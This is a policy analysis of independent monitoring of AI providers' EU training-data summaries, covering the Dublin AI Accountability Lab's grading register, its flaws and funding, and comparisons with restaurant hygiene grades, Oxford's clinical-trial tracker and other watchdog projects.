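A monitor can state as fact anything that readers can check, such as that a provider named no version of Common Crawl or gave contradictory answers in two documents about the same model. It can also report that a crawler broke a rule its provider claims to follow, if the logs and network addresses confirm it. It can state the result of a marker test as fact too, provided it gives the odds so that readers can judge the risk of error, as in "The planted string ranked third out of 1,000, which would happen by chance at most 0.3% of the time."

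Membership scores, unproven allegations and an article's presence in Common Crawl are reasons to doubt a disclosure, but they do not prove it false. In Reddit's case against Anthropic, a monitor could report the accusation and that the summary lists no scraped domains, but not that Anthropic concealed the scraping. The monitor could also ask Anthropic whether the training data included Reddit's pages, and publish the answer or report that Anthropic did not give one.

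When the tests find nothing wrong, monitors can say only that they found no contradiction, because "verified" would mean that someone had compared the summary with the training data.

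## Publishing the results and what they change

The AI Accountability Lab publishes its results at several levels of detail to serve different readers: a sortable table with two letter grades for each summary, percentage scores for each section, the evaluator's notes, and a saved copy of the summary. A letter grade is enough for a reader who only wants to know which providers did well, but an author looking for her own website needs the saved copy.

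### Where a letter misleads

The Swiss AI Initiative's first Apertus models received an A and an A+. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation dated 5 August, gave the next version only a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The section on scraped data scored 2% for transparency and 0% for usefulness, while every other section scored at least 75% on both measures. According to the evaluator's notes, the Swiss team had declared that it used crawlers but gave no details about them.

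The summary lost 83 of its 223 usefulness points because of that gap, which also put Apertus 1.5, with a C for transparency, below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a C+. Yet OpenAI named only Common Crawl in its list of large public datasets. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names 18 datasets and gives information on the licence for each. A researcher would learn far more from the Swiss summary, but a website owner who wanted to know whether the Swiss crawler had visited her site would agree with the C.

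The saved copy lets readers check the lab's work as well as the provider's. In the copy behind the August grade, the Swiss team answered "yes" on synthetic data without giving details, as it had for crawlers, but the lab still gave that section 100% for transparency. By 2 December the grades for Apertus 1.5 had risen to a B+ and an A+, so the C is out of date.

Similar letters can also hide large differences. The table gives usefulness scores from the AI Accountability Lab's December overview for four summaries with a C or a D+:

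| Section | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 47 (D+) | 53 (C) | 51 (C) | 58 (C) |
| Public datasets | 7 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| Scraped data | 24 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| User data | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Synthetic and other data | 70 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Data processing | 57 | 67 | 35 | 78 |

Mistral has the highest overall score of the four but the lowest for synthetic data. xAI's score of 100 for user data means that it reported training on user data and described it well, because the usefulness questions in that section apply only to providers that report such training. A customer who wants a model that wasn't trained on people's conversations can look for "N/A" in that column, then read the provider's answer in the saved copy.

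### What different readers can do

A rightsholder can skip the overall grade and go to the sections on public datasets, scraped data and data processing. If the provider named its datasets, she can search them for her work. If it didn't, the evaluator's notes list what is missing, and she can ask the provider for it. A low grade is not evidence that anyone copied her work. The AI Accountability Lab's *About Us & Contact* invites rightsholders to write in if they want help using an assessment.

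Business customers have more leverage because they can ask before they sign a contract. A company choosing between two models could ask each provider to fill in the blanks the lab found, or to state in writing whether it trains on customers' prompts. An A isn't a sign of low legal risk, since the grade measures how well the provider described its data, not whether the provider had the right to use it.

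Journalists can use the sortable table and the list of missing summaries to compare providers quickly and to question a company that calls the duty too burdensome. Blankvoort and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that if small teams of researchers and open-source developers can publish a good summary, well-funded companies should be able to as well. A careful journalist would give the date of the grade, open the saved copy, and make clear that the grade applies to the document, not the model.

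The notes are most useful to providers. The lab rates each fault's severity as low, medium or high and offers to reassess a revised summary. Its suggestions vary in quality. Most of its list for Apertus 1.5 is stock phrases, and only the short introductory paragraph identifies the missing crawler details.

Anyone who wants to count answers across many summaries is better served by Maynard's downloadable dataset than by the register's separate web pages.

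### Why intermediaries matter

Few chatbot users will read any of this. Shen and colleagues cite Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that most people find mandatory disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful. Many readers cannot understand even food labels, which are much shorter than a training-data summary. A former head of the US Food and Drug Administration complained that understanding them took "the hermeneutic abilities of a Talmudic scholar".

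Disclosures can still work if a few specialists read them and act for everyone else. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* lists some candidates. Data protection advocates could check whether a provider anonymised its data, and anti-discrimination groups could look for sources likely to introduce prejudice. Start-ups could learn which kinds of data are worth licensing. Competitors may also help. In the United States, the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice, a case few shoppers could have afforded to bring.

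This argument is persuasive, but it makes detail more important. An authors' society could search a list of domains or datasets on behalf of thousands of members, but it can do very little with "publicly available web data", however many experts it employs. A grade helps intermediaries decide which summaries to read, but it cannot supply facts the provider left out.

### Do grades reward well-filled forms?

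Some critics think the forms themselves ask for too little. Open Future proposed its own blueprint for the template and considers the official version much weaker, partly because it accepts broad size ranges. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such mandates won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasoning that shape AI systems stay hidden. For example, a provider may state that it removed "toxic" documents without explaining who decided what counted as toxic, or why. The provider could get full marks for that field, and readers still wouldn't know which communities' writing it had removed.

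Large companies may also engage in "transparency-washing," disclosing enough to give an impression of change without changing anything substantial. Shen and colleagues attribute this worry to the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute. A public grade could help companies give that impression, because a B is easier to advertise than a long form.

The usefulness grade partly addresses the problem of providers completing fields in a way that nobody can act on, by taking points off when they do. Many large companies have a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab also reports that some providers used their summaries to make marketing claims instead of giving the information requested.

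But the scheme gives a provider that cares only about its grade a reason to deny using a source instead of admitting it and saying little more. The Swiss team behind Apertus 1.5 got lower grades because it answered "yes" on crawlers but gave incomplete details. If it had answered "no", the rest of the section wouldn't have applied, and the same summary would have scored about 93% for transparency (an A) and 97% for usefulness (an A+). The lab could reduce this incentive by displaying "declared but not described" as a separate label, next to a grade for the rest of the summary.

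### How providers answered

Google and OpenAI had some basis for the uncertainty they expressed to Euractiv in January 2026. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was still assessing whether newer models fell under immediate obligations, though it was willing to impose fines.

Euractiv covered the Dublin researchers' search on 2 March, two days before their own article in Tech Policy Press. At that point only the Apertus team had replied, promising to do better in its next summary. Hugging Face had also replied by July, and both were very positive about the work, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Updates from Providers!* (2026). Hugging Face pointed out that parts of the template could be read differently, and the lab is considering this as it refines its method. The lab called the Apertus summary a role model.

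These two providers already had good grades, so their goodwill is weak evidence of how a company with a D would react. On 7 August Euractiv published another article on the subject, quoting both providers and the AI Office. Its headline described the AI companies as "at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures". By then several of the largest companies had published summaries, and the argument had moved from whether they would publish to how much they would disclose.

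The Apertus team's next summary, the July one for Apertus 1.5, is a test of its promise. It describes the text as "public text-only datasets derived mainly from web documents", almost the same phrase that the lab had called too generic. The team also left information about consent and toxic content in the wrong field. The general information section's scores for clarity, completeness and comprehension were unchanged. The most cooperative provider repeated these faults, so an evaluator's notes evidently don't guarantee changes, even when the provider agrees with them.

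The Swiss team, however, almost certainly fixed the much larger fault with crawlers by adding the missing details after the evaluation. The usefulness score for that section rose from 0 to 100 between August and December, and a change in the lab's method could hardly have produced that rise if the section were still blank.

### The evidence from restaurant grades

The best-known evidence that public grades change behaviour comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene cards for restaurant windows, with an A for an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used the fact that cities in the county made the cards compulsory at different times. They found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene.

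Inspectors may have marked more generously once a letter grade depended on the score, so higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner. Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They estimated that the cards had reduced admissions by about 20%, a figure that advocates of public grading often cite.

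Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined that estimate in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and adding records of illnesses that must be reported by law. The 20% effect did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the cards arrived, so illness there would have fallen anyway. When they applied the original test to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their restaurant grading, they found the same apparent effect.

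This leaves better evidence that grades raise scores than that they protect diners. The same could happen with AI, where summaries might improve while providers go on collecting data exactly as before. (Daniel Ho, who led the restaurant study, is also one of Shen's co-authors.)

Public grading is also more likely to work for restaurants than for AI providers. Customers see the card at the door when they are deciding where to eat, and the inspector who awards the grade can close the restaurant. The Dublin lab publishes its grades on a university website and has no power over providers. If even restaurant cards have doubtful health benefits, there is little reason to expect ordinary users to reform AI companies by checking the register.

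Letter grades also lose their value when nearly everyone gets the same one. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that almost every restaurant in San Diego had an A. The Dublin transparency grades cluster around C, so a provider that improves modestly is unlikely to stand out.

### Grades, press or enforcement?

The number of known summaries rose from five in January to 80 in December. Over the same period, the researchers published their grades, the press criticised the companies, and the Commission gained the power to fine them.

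OpenAI's timing suggests that the prospect of fines, more than bad publicity, led it to publish a summary. The company launched GPT-5.5 in April, seven weeks after the March articles, apparently without a summary, although the launch was a good opportunity to publish one. It added one only in June, when fines were less than two months away.

Grades before and after an evaluation are another kind of evidence. In this table, the transparency score comes before the usefulness score:

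| Provider | Earlier summary | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 1.5 in August: 54 / 61 | Apertus 1.5 in December: 86 / 96 |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 in January: 33 / 25 | Phi-4 in December: 32 / 24 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 67 / 47 | GPT-6 Astra: 66 / 47 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 57 / 48 | Claude Haiku 5.5: 60 / 49 |

Phi-4 is the most informative case because its summary isn't due until August 2027, so Microsoft has faced a public F for usefulness without any immediate threat of a fine. There is no sign that it has revised the document. Its newer summaries are much better, but those are for models that the Commission can already act on. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra has the same usefulness score as GPT-5.5's in every section, so the company seems to have reused its answers, including their faults. Anthropic's summary has improved slightly, but all eight of the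 company's graded summaries have a usefulness score of 24 for scraped data.

Naming companies that have published nothing may not have had much effect either. The lab singled out GPT-5.6 Sol in August, but the model was still on the list of missing summaries in December. By then, only two of the seven Chinese companies named in the same post had known summaries. ByteDance, which the lab hadn't named, also did.

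Companies may have good reason to accept a poor grade. Shen and colleagues argue that under California's training-data law, a developer may rationally accept a small penalty for disclosing too little rather than risk a copyright or privacy lawsuit over what it discloses. A grade carries no penalty, so the same reasoning applies even more strongly. European fines are large enough to change that calculation.

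The evidence so far suggests that enforcement was the main reason providers published summaries. The grades had at most a modest effect on the summaries' quality, mainly among providers that already wanted to do well. Enforcement may also make the grades more effective, because a company could ignore a university's grade until it learns that a regulator is reading it too.

Knowing when each summary first appeared would help to separate these causes. The register records when a provider last updated a summary, which may be much later. Researchers could use archived web pages to find when all 80 first appeared and see whether they cluster after the March articles, just before 2 August, or after the Commission's first requests for information on 24 August. They could then compare models that the Commission can act on now with those whose summaries aren't due until 2027. Grades and press coverage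 affect both groups, but only the first can be fined for now. If summaries improved equally in both groups, publicity would be the more likely cause.

An experiment would be more convincing. The lab could send its notes privately to a random half of providers, publish its notes on the others at once, and count the revisions after three months. But the 80 summaries come from only 28 providers, and providers tend to reuse answers across summaries, so the experiment would detect only a large effect. The lab could get more comparisons by publishing a random half of the faults in each provider's summaries first and checking whether the provider fixed those sooner. In either design, the lab would have to withhold some findings for a few months from rightsholders who could use them.

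## Running a monitor from a university

A register of training-data summaries starts to go out of date when its researchers stop searching, because providers release new models, rewrite old summaries and move files. Summaries for older models aren't due until August 2027, so covering them all will take researchers several years. A university can keep the register's website and archive online for that long, but it may not pay anyone to continue checking documents once a grant ends.

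### What Trinity College Dublin provides

According to Blankvoort and colleagues, the AI Accountability Lab hosts and maintains the register's website. The lab also keeps its reports on GitHub, a platform that records every change to a file, and invites outsiders to report errors, discuss the work or contribute to it. Anyone can copy public files from GitHub, so another group could carry on from the existing reports if the lab closed.

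The university setting helps in other ways. The researchers published their grading scheme as a peer-reviewed conference paper, so people outside the lab examined the method, though not the later grades. Students could do some of the grading, since many of the 242 metrics only require checking whether a particular piece of information is there. A university can also afford lawyers if a provider threatens to sue over a grade.

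The site uses the lab's own domain name rather than Trinity's, so it could lose its address if nobody renews the domain. The lab also depends heavily on one academic, Abeba Birhane, who founded and leads it, according to the ADAPT Centre. A university lab can easily move or close when its leader leaves.

Mozilla paid for the study, and Mozilla's Maximilian Gahntz supervised the project and co-wrote the paper. The lab's other funders are the AI Collaborative (an initiative of the Omidyar Group), the Bestseller Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation. The ADAPT Centre, which houses the lab, has grants from Science Foundation Ireland and the EU's regional development fund. The lab has promised to host the site long term, which is cheap, but paying people to grade every new summary is a much larger commitment. Blankvoort and colleagues claim only that the hosting gives their work "a degree of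 sustainability and longevity".

### The amount of work

By 2 December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries. The number of judgements needed to score them all is at most:

80 × 242 = 19,360

The real number of judgements is lower than 19,360 because some metrics don't apply to every summary. At one minute each, the full 19,360 would take one evaluator about 323 hours, or eight working weeks. A second person then goes through the scores with the first, which could double or triple the total. The one-minute figure is a guess, and it leaves out the time spent finding the documents and writing notes on them.

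The lab is already falling behind on grading. On 7 August it reported that it had assessed 39 summaries. In the next 117 days the researchers found another 41 but added grades for only 25, which left 16 ungraded. One of these is the summary for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model that many readers will want to look up. The register links to the ungraded summaries, so people can still read them.

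If providers keep publishing at that rate, the lab will have about five new summaries to grade every two weeks. On the same one-minute assumption, scoring them would take about ten hours a week, and checking the scores would take at least another ten. That is half a full-time job, not counting time spent searching for documents or answering providers' complaints. The workload could rise sharply in August 2027, when summaries for older models are all due.

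If the lab added ten metrics to its scheme, it would need up to 640 new judgements to update the 64 existing sets of grades. Blankvoort and colleagues designed the scheme so that they can change some metrics without rescoring everything else. Providers often reuse their answers, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, so software could save more time by comparing the new file with the old one and picking out the changed answers, which are the only ones evaluators would need to score.

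### Oxford's trackers of clinical trials

Researchers at the University of Oxford have run a similar monitor, with far more automation, since February 2018. It tracks compliance with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, a US law that requires certain trials of drugs and medical devices to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 12 months. Doctors and patients use trial results to choose treatments, and they can be misled if unfavourable results never appear. Publishing in a journal doesn't satisfy the law, because journal articles often leave out outcomes or safety data that the registry's standard form requires.

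Ben Goldacre devised the tracker, Nicholas DeVito did the research and Seb Bacon wrote the software. As the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains, they turned the legal rules into code, which works roughly like this:

1. The program downloads the trial records from ClinicalTrials.gov.
2. It works out from public details in each record whether the law covers the trial. The registry's staff know which trials are covered but don't publish that information.
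3. It takes the date of the last visit at which researchers measured the main outcomes, or the expected date if the record gives no actual one, and adds 12 months. If the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) has a certificate allowing a delay, the program adds two more years, the longest delay possible.
4. It waits another 30 days in case the registry is slow to post results, then checks whether the sponsor has submitted any.
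5. If not, it marks the trial as overdue and adds $11,569 to the sponsor's possible fine for each further day.

The allowances for certificates and delays favour sponsors, so "overdue" is a fairly cautious label. The estimated fines are less cautious, because the program calculates them as if the FDA, which enforces the law, had sent each sponsor a notice the day after the deadline. The agency must send this notice and wait 30 days before it can fine a sponsor. A trial that is 100 days past the notice period adds about $1.16 million to the total, even if the FDA has never written to its sponsor.

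Those totals grew quickly because the FDA did so little. RAPS (2018), a news service for regulatory specialists, reported that when the tracker went live, the AllTrials campaign wrote to the FDA that the agency had "not issued a single fine". A year later the Bennett Institute counted over 1,000 overdue trials and over $2 billion in possible fines, and still had no evidence that the FDA had imposed any. The team's 2020 study in *The Lancet* found that sponsors had complied with the law in fewer than half of cases. The University of Oxford estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

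CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance* describes a later count in which compliance was no better. Of 8,863 trials that had to report, only 3,499 (39.5%) had complied. Companies complied in 45.2% of their 3,951 trials, which implies a rate of about 35% for universities, public bodies and other sponsors.

The Oxford team also used articles and letters to put pressure on sponsors and the FDA. According to the Bennett Institute's *FDAAA TrialsTracker milestones*, it wrote a series for *The BMJ* about individual unreported trials, including one on nicotine replacement for pregnant smokers, and joined AllTrials in sending the FDA weekly letters. Many sponsors and other organisations told the team they used its trackers to make sure trials were reported on time. This is encouraging, but sponsors who write to a monitor are probably more conscientious than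 most.

The FDA moved slowly. After another group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned it, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings to sponsors but refused to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In 2026 it contacted more than 2,200 sponsors about missing results, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2200 Sponsors*. Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* describes these messages as a chance to comply before formal notices follow, and cites the agency's own figure that 29.6% of the trials the law probably covers are unreported. That figure isn't directly comparable with Oxford's compliance rates, because a trial that reports late has missed its deadline but no longer counts as unreported.

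It is hard to tell how much the tracker contributed to this change. But the messages came eight years after its launch, so a monitor with a two- or three-year grant would have closed long before the regulator acted on this scale.

In July 2026 the tracker was still running, using registry data from 3 July, and the team planned the next update for 14 July, an 11-day gap. On its project page, *TrialsTracker*, the Bennett Institute still promises updates every working day. Money seems to be a constraint. The team had planned daily updates only as far as resources allowed, and it asks visitors for resources to build more tools. The institute's holding page, *The TrialsTracker Project*, lists five tools, including a monthly tracker of European trials that ranks individual companies and universities. The institute promises to combine them in one set of dashboards "resource permitting".

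The tracker has kept running on limited resources largely because software does the routine counting. Every trial in the US registry has a record with the same fields, so a program can calculate thousands of deadlines at once. The Dublin researchers have no such registry, and much of what they grade is free text. Like the Oxford team, they have to work out from incomplete public information who owes a disclosure.

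### Monitors that stopped or shrank

Stein-Perlman worked alone on AI Lab Watch, which graded leading AI companies on safety. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described it as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. In AI Lab Watch's *i made a new safety scorecard*, he also announced a companion site on how companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, which he planned to expand in June. He believed the site was almost the only analysis of its kind.

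Updates stopped within months, probably because the project's only author stopped working on it and there was nobody to take over. Losing a grant or a host is an unlikely cause, since the project started without either. A university might have helped by supplying a colleague, but only if someone had been paid or persuaded to do the job.

The Stanford Internet Observatory was well known despite having a staff of only eight. It studied the abuse of social media, including false rumours about elections, and had recently published research on child sexual abuse material in AI training data. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, left that post in November 2023. In June 2024 its research director, Renée DiResta, left after Stanford didn't renew her contract, and other staff were told to look for new jobs, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*.

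Accounts of the cause differ. A subcommittee led by the Republican congressman Jim Jordan had accused researchers, officials and technology companies of colluding to suppress conservative speech, an accusation they denied. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Stamos and DiResta were also defendants in a private lawsuit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* quotes a *Washington Post* report that two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries had cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees. Staff and students had also faced online harassment. Tech Policy Press' *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* records that Jordan took credit when news of the departures broke.

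Stanford denied that it had dismantled the Stanford Internet Observatory because of outside pressure. The Observatory said in a statement that its founding grants would soon run out and that it was looking for new money. It said its work on child safety, its journal and its conference would continue under another professor, Jeff Hancock. The Observatory also warned that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling academic research.

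Both explanations are probably partly right. Grants were ending, and a group that attracts subpoenas and lawsuits is harder to fund and more expensive to keep. It is unclear how much each mattered. Stanford paid legal bills that few small non-profits could have afforded, but it didn't provide permanent jobs or protect researchers from being sued by name.

Trinity College Dublin is less exposed to the US Congress, but several funders of its lab are American. The next case shows how political change in the United States can damage a monitor through its funding.

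Ranking Digital Rights scores technology and telecoms companies on policies that affect privacy and free expression. It developed at New America, a think tank in Washington, and by 2020 it had over a dozen staff, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ranking Digital Rights pays tribute to departing founder Rebecca MacKinnon*. The Ford Foundation gave it $600,000 in core support for the two years to April 2023, and the US State Department also funded it. Ranking Digital Rights paid New America for administration and refused money from any company it ranked or might rank later.

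In January 2024 Ranking Digital Rights moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that assesses companies' effects on people and the environment. It published its next assessment of the largest technology platforms in April 2025, when its new host was already in trouble. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) notes that this was the first such assessment in three years.

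In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the executive director, Gerbrand Haverkamp, attributes the crisis to several causes: the US government had dismantled its foreign aid agency, European governments were spending more on defence, these changes had affected American philanthropy, and the alliance had just expanded to assess 2,000 companies in a single cycle. The alliance lost 49 staff and dissolved its seven subject teams, one of which had housed Ranking Digital Rights.

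Ranking Digital Rights became independent in April 2026. In its announcement, *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* (2026), the four signatories thank the alliance for supporting the move. The alliance's cuts are the most likely reason for it, though the announcement doesn't give them as the reason. Superbloom, a design organisation, is now the project's fiscal sponsor, which means it receives and manages the project's money. Ranking Digital Rights later unexpectedly received a major award from the settlement of a data breach lawsuit. Such a windfall can keep a monitor running for a while, but a monitor can't plan its staff budget on the assumption that it will receive another.

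The same cuts affected other monitors, including OONI, which measures internet censorship worldwide. OONI warned that its work was at risk after many US government sources of funding disappeared in 2025. It joined a crowdfunding campaign in which small donations could have a large effect. Crowdfunding may work for a tool with many users, but a register used mainly by lawyers, journalists and researchers would probably attract fewer donors.

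### What would keep a register going

It would help most if providers filed their summaries as structured data. A program could then check dates, version numbers, named datasets and whether a domain list is attached, much as Oxford's program checks trial records. People would still have to judge whether an explanation is clear, but could spend most of their time on that. The Commission's planned online form could produce such data, particularly if it fed the central portal that the Dublin researchers want.

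Until then, several groups could share the grading. Independent researchers and activists in more than 40 countries have adapted the Ranking Digital Rights index, and another organisation now co-leads its main research. The Dublin lab has published its metrics and weights, so a second university could take over grading some providers. Both would first need to grade the same few summaries in a trial to confirm that their grades are consistent.

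Each project also needs a named successor with access to the domain name, the GitHub account, the saved summaries and the score sheets. The paper on the grading scheme is already on Zenodo, a public archive for research. The lab could deposit a dated copy of the register there every few months, which would preserve the evidence if the website went offline.

A register needs funding that pays for staff over several years, not only for a study. A project grant suits inventing a grading scheme, which ends in a paper, but the routine work that follows gives researchers little new to publish. Core funding, like the Ford Foundation's grant, lets an organisation pay for that work. On the rough estimate above, the Dublin register would need at least one permanent post, with a second person available for checking. A university could pay for this itself if it counted maintaining a public record as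 part of its job.

If money runs short, the lab should cut grading before searching. A list of links helps an author even without grades, and keeping it up to date takes far less work than scoring 242 metrics. The lab could also grade only one summary from each group of nearly identical ones and tell readers which answers differ.

A monitor that shuts down should put the closing date at the top of every page. The Oxford tracker shows when its data was collected and when the next update is planned, so readers can see if it has fallen behind. A date matters most on the Dublin list of missing summaries, because readers of an abandoned, undated page could wrongly blame providers that had since published their summaries.

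## Holding the monitor to account

Nobody licenses the people who grade AI companies' disclosures, and a provider that gets a poor grade has no tribunal to appeal to. Readers therefore have to judge an unofficial grader by how easily they can check its work. A careful grader publishes its criteria, shows the evidence for each score, has two people score independently, lets the provider reply, dates its corrections and declares its interests. The Dublin register is strong on published criteria but weaker on most of the other practices. Stanford's index is better at showing evidence and allowing replies, but its team has closer ties to the companies it scores.

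### Criteria and evidence

The AI Accountability Lab publishes every metric with its weight, so a provider can score its own summary before the lab does. Some metrics still depend heavily on the scorer's judgment. "Document must be readable" and "Document should be comprehensible" are worth three points each, and the lab doesn't explain the difference. The Stanford index gives an example of a good answer for each indicator, and it would help if the lab did the same for each metric.

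The criteria for the list of missing summaries are less detailed. The lab asks whether a model is general enough, probably took enough computation to train, comes from a commercial activity and is on the EU market. It doesn't publish its answers for individual models, and it is still working out which models need a summary.

The evidence behind the grades varies from page to page. In its notes on scraped data for GPT-5.5, the AI Accountability Lab reports under correctness that OpenAI gave its collection dates in the wrong format. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the lab gives the same correctness score (65.59%) but only a stock comment, "The information must be correct and accurate". The score fits a loss of 32 points out of 93, with 7 for the date format and 25 for the accuracy of a domain list that OpenAI never provided. Neither fault is a false statement, but a reader who saw only the stock comment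 could easily conclude that OpenAI had made one about its scraping.

Stanford's team publishes its evidence next to each score. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero on the first indicator, which covers how the company acquires data, and shows the passage from OpenAI's documentation used to justify the score. Readers who think the passage deserved a point can use it to dispute the score. The Dublin researchers recorded their first scores in a spreadsheet, so they could do something similar by posting a score sheet with each evaluation.

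### Second scorers

Stanford's independent scorers agreed more often in 2025 than in either earlier edition, and settled their 138 disagreements by discussion. The Dublin reviewer, by contrast, started from the evaluator's scores. Blankvoort and colleagues kept the same evaluator and reviewer for their first five summaries for consistency, but this means one person's marking habits affect every grade.

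The lack of any recorded disagreement in as many as 1,210 judgements is less reassuring than it sounds, because Stanford's scorers disagreed on about one answer in ten even though all their questions were yes-or-no. The Dublin reviewer probably deferred to the scores already on the page.

A second person could score six of the 64 graded summaries without seeing the first scores. This would take at most 1,452 judgements, or only about 24 hours at one minute each. The lab could then publish the rate of agreement for each type of metric.

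### AI-assisted grading

AI could quickly grade the lab's backlog of summaries, and the best evidence on its reliability comes from the Stanford index. For each indicator, Wan and colleagues had their AI agent return a score, its confidence, a justification, and evidence with links, but they used only the evidence. Overall, the agent missed less than the researchers did in a search that took weeks.

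The agent did worst on upstream indicators, which include training data and so are the closest to a training-data summary. It found extra information on at most one of these indicators per company and missed information on up to eight. Grading a summary should be easier in one respect, because the evaluator can give the AI the whole document. But Wan and colleagues tested how well the agent found information, which is a different skill from judging whether a passage is clear enough.

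Small error rates matter in a scheme with 242 metrics. An AI grader that was right 95% of the time would make about 12 mistakes on a summary to which every metric applied, and one mistake could be enough to change a grade. GPT-5.5 scored 47.52% of the 323 applicable points for usefulness. If a grader wrongly gave it full marks on one 25-point metric, its score would rise to about 55% and its grade from D+ to C.

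The choice of model also creates a conflict of interest, since the strongest models come from companies on the register. Using two models from rival companies and having a person review any scores that differ would reduce the problem. Requiring the models to quote the passage behind each score would also help, since a person can check a quotation in seconds.

Blankvoort and colleagues state that they used no generative AI to write their paper, but that statement doesn't cover the grades the lab has added since. The lab could fill that gap by stating on each evaluation page whether AI helped with the scoring.

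### Replies and corrections

Wan and colleagues sent every company its initial scores, including those that had refused to take part, and later sent the final reports for a last check. Letting companies respond catches errors, but it can also turn into bargaining, which favours companies with staff to spare. Publishing the scores from before and after the responses would show how much each company gained.

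The Dublin researchers invited some providers to discuss their first grades, but apparently not Microsoft. They weren't sure whether Microsoft meant its document as a legal summary, and an email to the company might have settled the question.

Providers can now ask for a reassessment by email or on GitHub. The lab could improve on this by sending each provider its draft scores, allowing ten working days for a reply, and printing the reply beside the grade. It would then correct factual errors but keep its own judgement on matters such as clarity.

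Corrections are harder to follow. The lab dates each evaluation, which is good practice, but its GPT-5.5 page still has the wrong launch date and a grade for a version that OpenAI has since replaced. Most of the faults remain in the newer version, so the grade would probably be similar, but readers have to compare the two versions to find out.

When a score changes, as those for Apertus and Phi-4 did during 2026, readers need to know whether the lab fixed a mistake, revised its method or scored a new document. A dated line with the old score, the new score and the reason would be enough. The paper also needs a correction, because it describes a different calculation from the one the researchers used.

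### Mozilla and the stricter template

Mozilla's funding of the Dublin study is stated in the paper, but the role of its AI policy lead, Maximilian Gahntz, is less clear. He is the third named author, yet in the acknowledgements only Blankvoort and Pandit are credited with the writing, and Gahntz is thanked for "provisioning and supervision". If an employee of the funder supervised the project, readers should know whether he influenced the weights.

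Mozilla had also taken a position on what the template should contain. Open Future's *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency* presents a blueprint that the two organisations developed before the official version came out. Gahntz helped write the accompanying policy brief, according to Hugging Face. The updated version, Open Future's *AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024), asked for details that the official form leaves out, such as how providers sampled their data and how they recruited the crowd workers who labelled it. The Dublin paper thanks Zuzanna Warso, who led the brief, and should also have mentioned the blueprint, which is missing from its reference list.

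This history doesn't show that the grades are wrong. Somebody who wanted a stricter form might mark every provider too harshly, but would have no obvious reason to favour one company over another. This bias is therefore less likely to affect the rankings than the letter grades.

The metrics also follow the official form. OpenAI describes material that it and its vendors created under "other sources of data", and the metrics for that section do not cover how a company recruited the workers. However, a preference for fuller disclosure may have influenced the decision to count optional fields as mandatory.

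A more ordinary conflict of interest could create bias in the opposite direction. Google, one of the graded providers, has long supplied most of Mozilla's income by paying to be the default search engine in the Firefox browser. Google's transparency score for public datasets is just 6 out of 100, so there is no sign of favouritism, but the paper's declarations don't mention the payments.

Other ties could make the researchers sympathetic to small, open developers, which have the best grades. A Hugging Face employee advised on the blueprint, and Hugging Face's summary later earned two B+ grades. The AI Accountability Lab's *About Us & Contact* lists Blankvoort as a researcher at the European Open Source AI Index. The lab's publications include *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), which Pandit co-wrote with the lab's head, Abeba Birhane. Readers who suspect bias can check the simplest metrics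 themselves, such as whether a provider named its datasets, and the small developers lead on those too.

Blankvoort and colleagues warn that five summaries from before enforcement may not be typical of later practice, and that some providers may dispute the scheme to avoid exposing problems in their documents. They also acknowledge the lack of stakeholder validation and plan to involve providers, rightsholders, civil society and the AI Office in a later version.

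The lack of validation matters most for the usefulness grade, because it predicts what readers can do with a summary and nobody has tested it on readers. The lab could give a few dozen authors and website owners summaries with different grades and ask them to find out whether a particular site is among the sources. If people did no better with summaries graded A than with those graded D+, the lab would need to change the weights.

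### Stanford's ties to industry

Wan and colleagues publish a statement of interests for each author. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team states that it had finalised all scores by then, that Klyman took no further part, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. The statement doesn't include the date when he and Google began discussing the job, which matters because the main scoring ran from July to September. Google's score fell by six points that year, so there is no sign that the company benefited.

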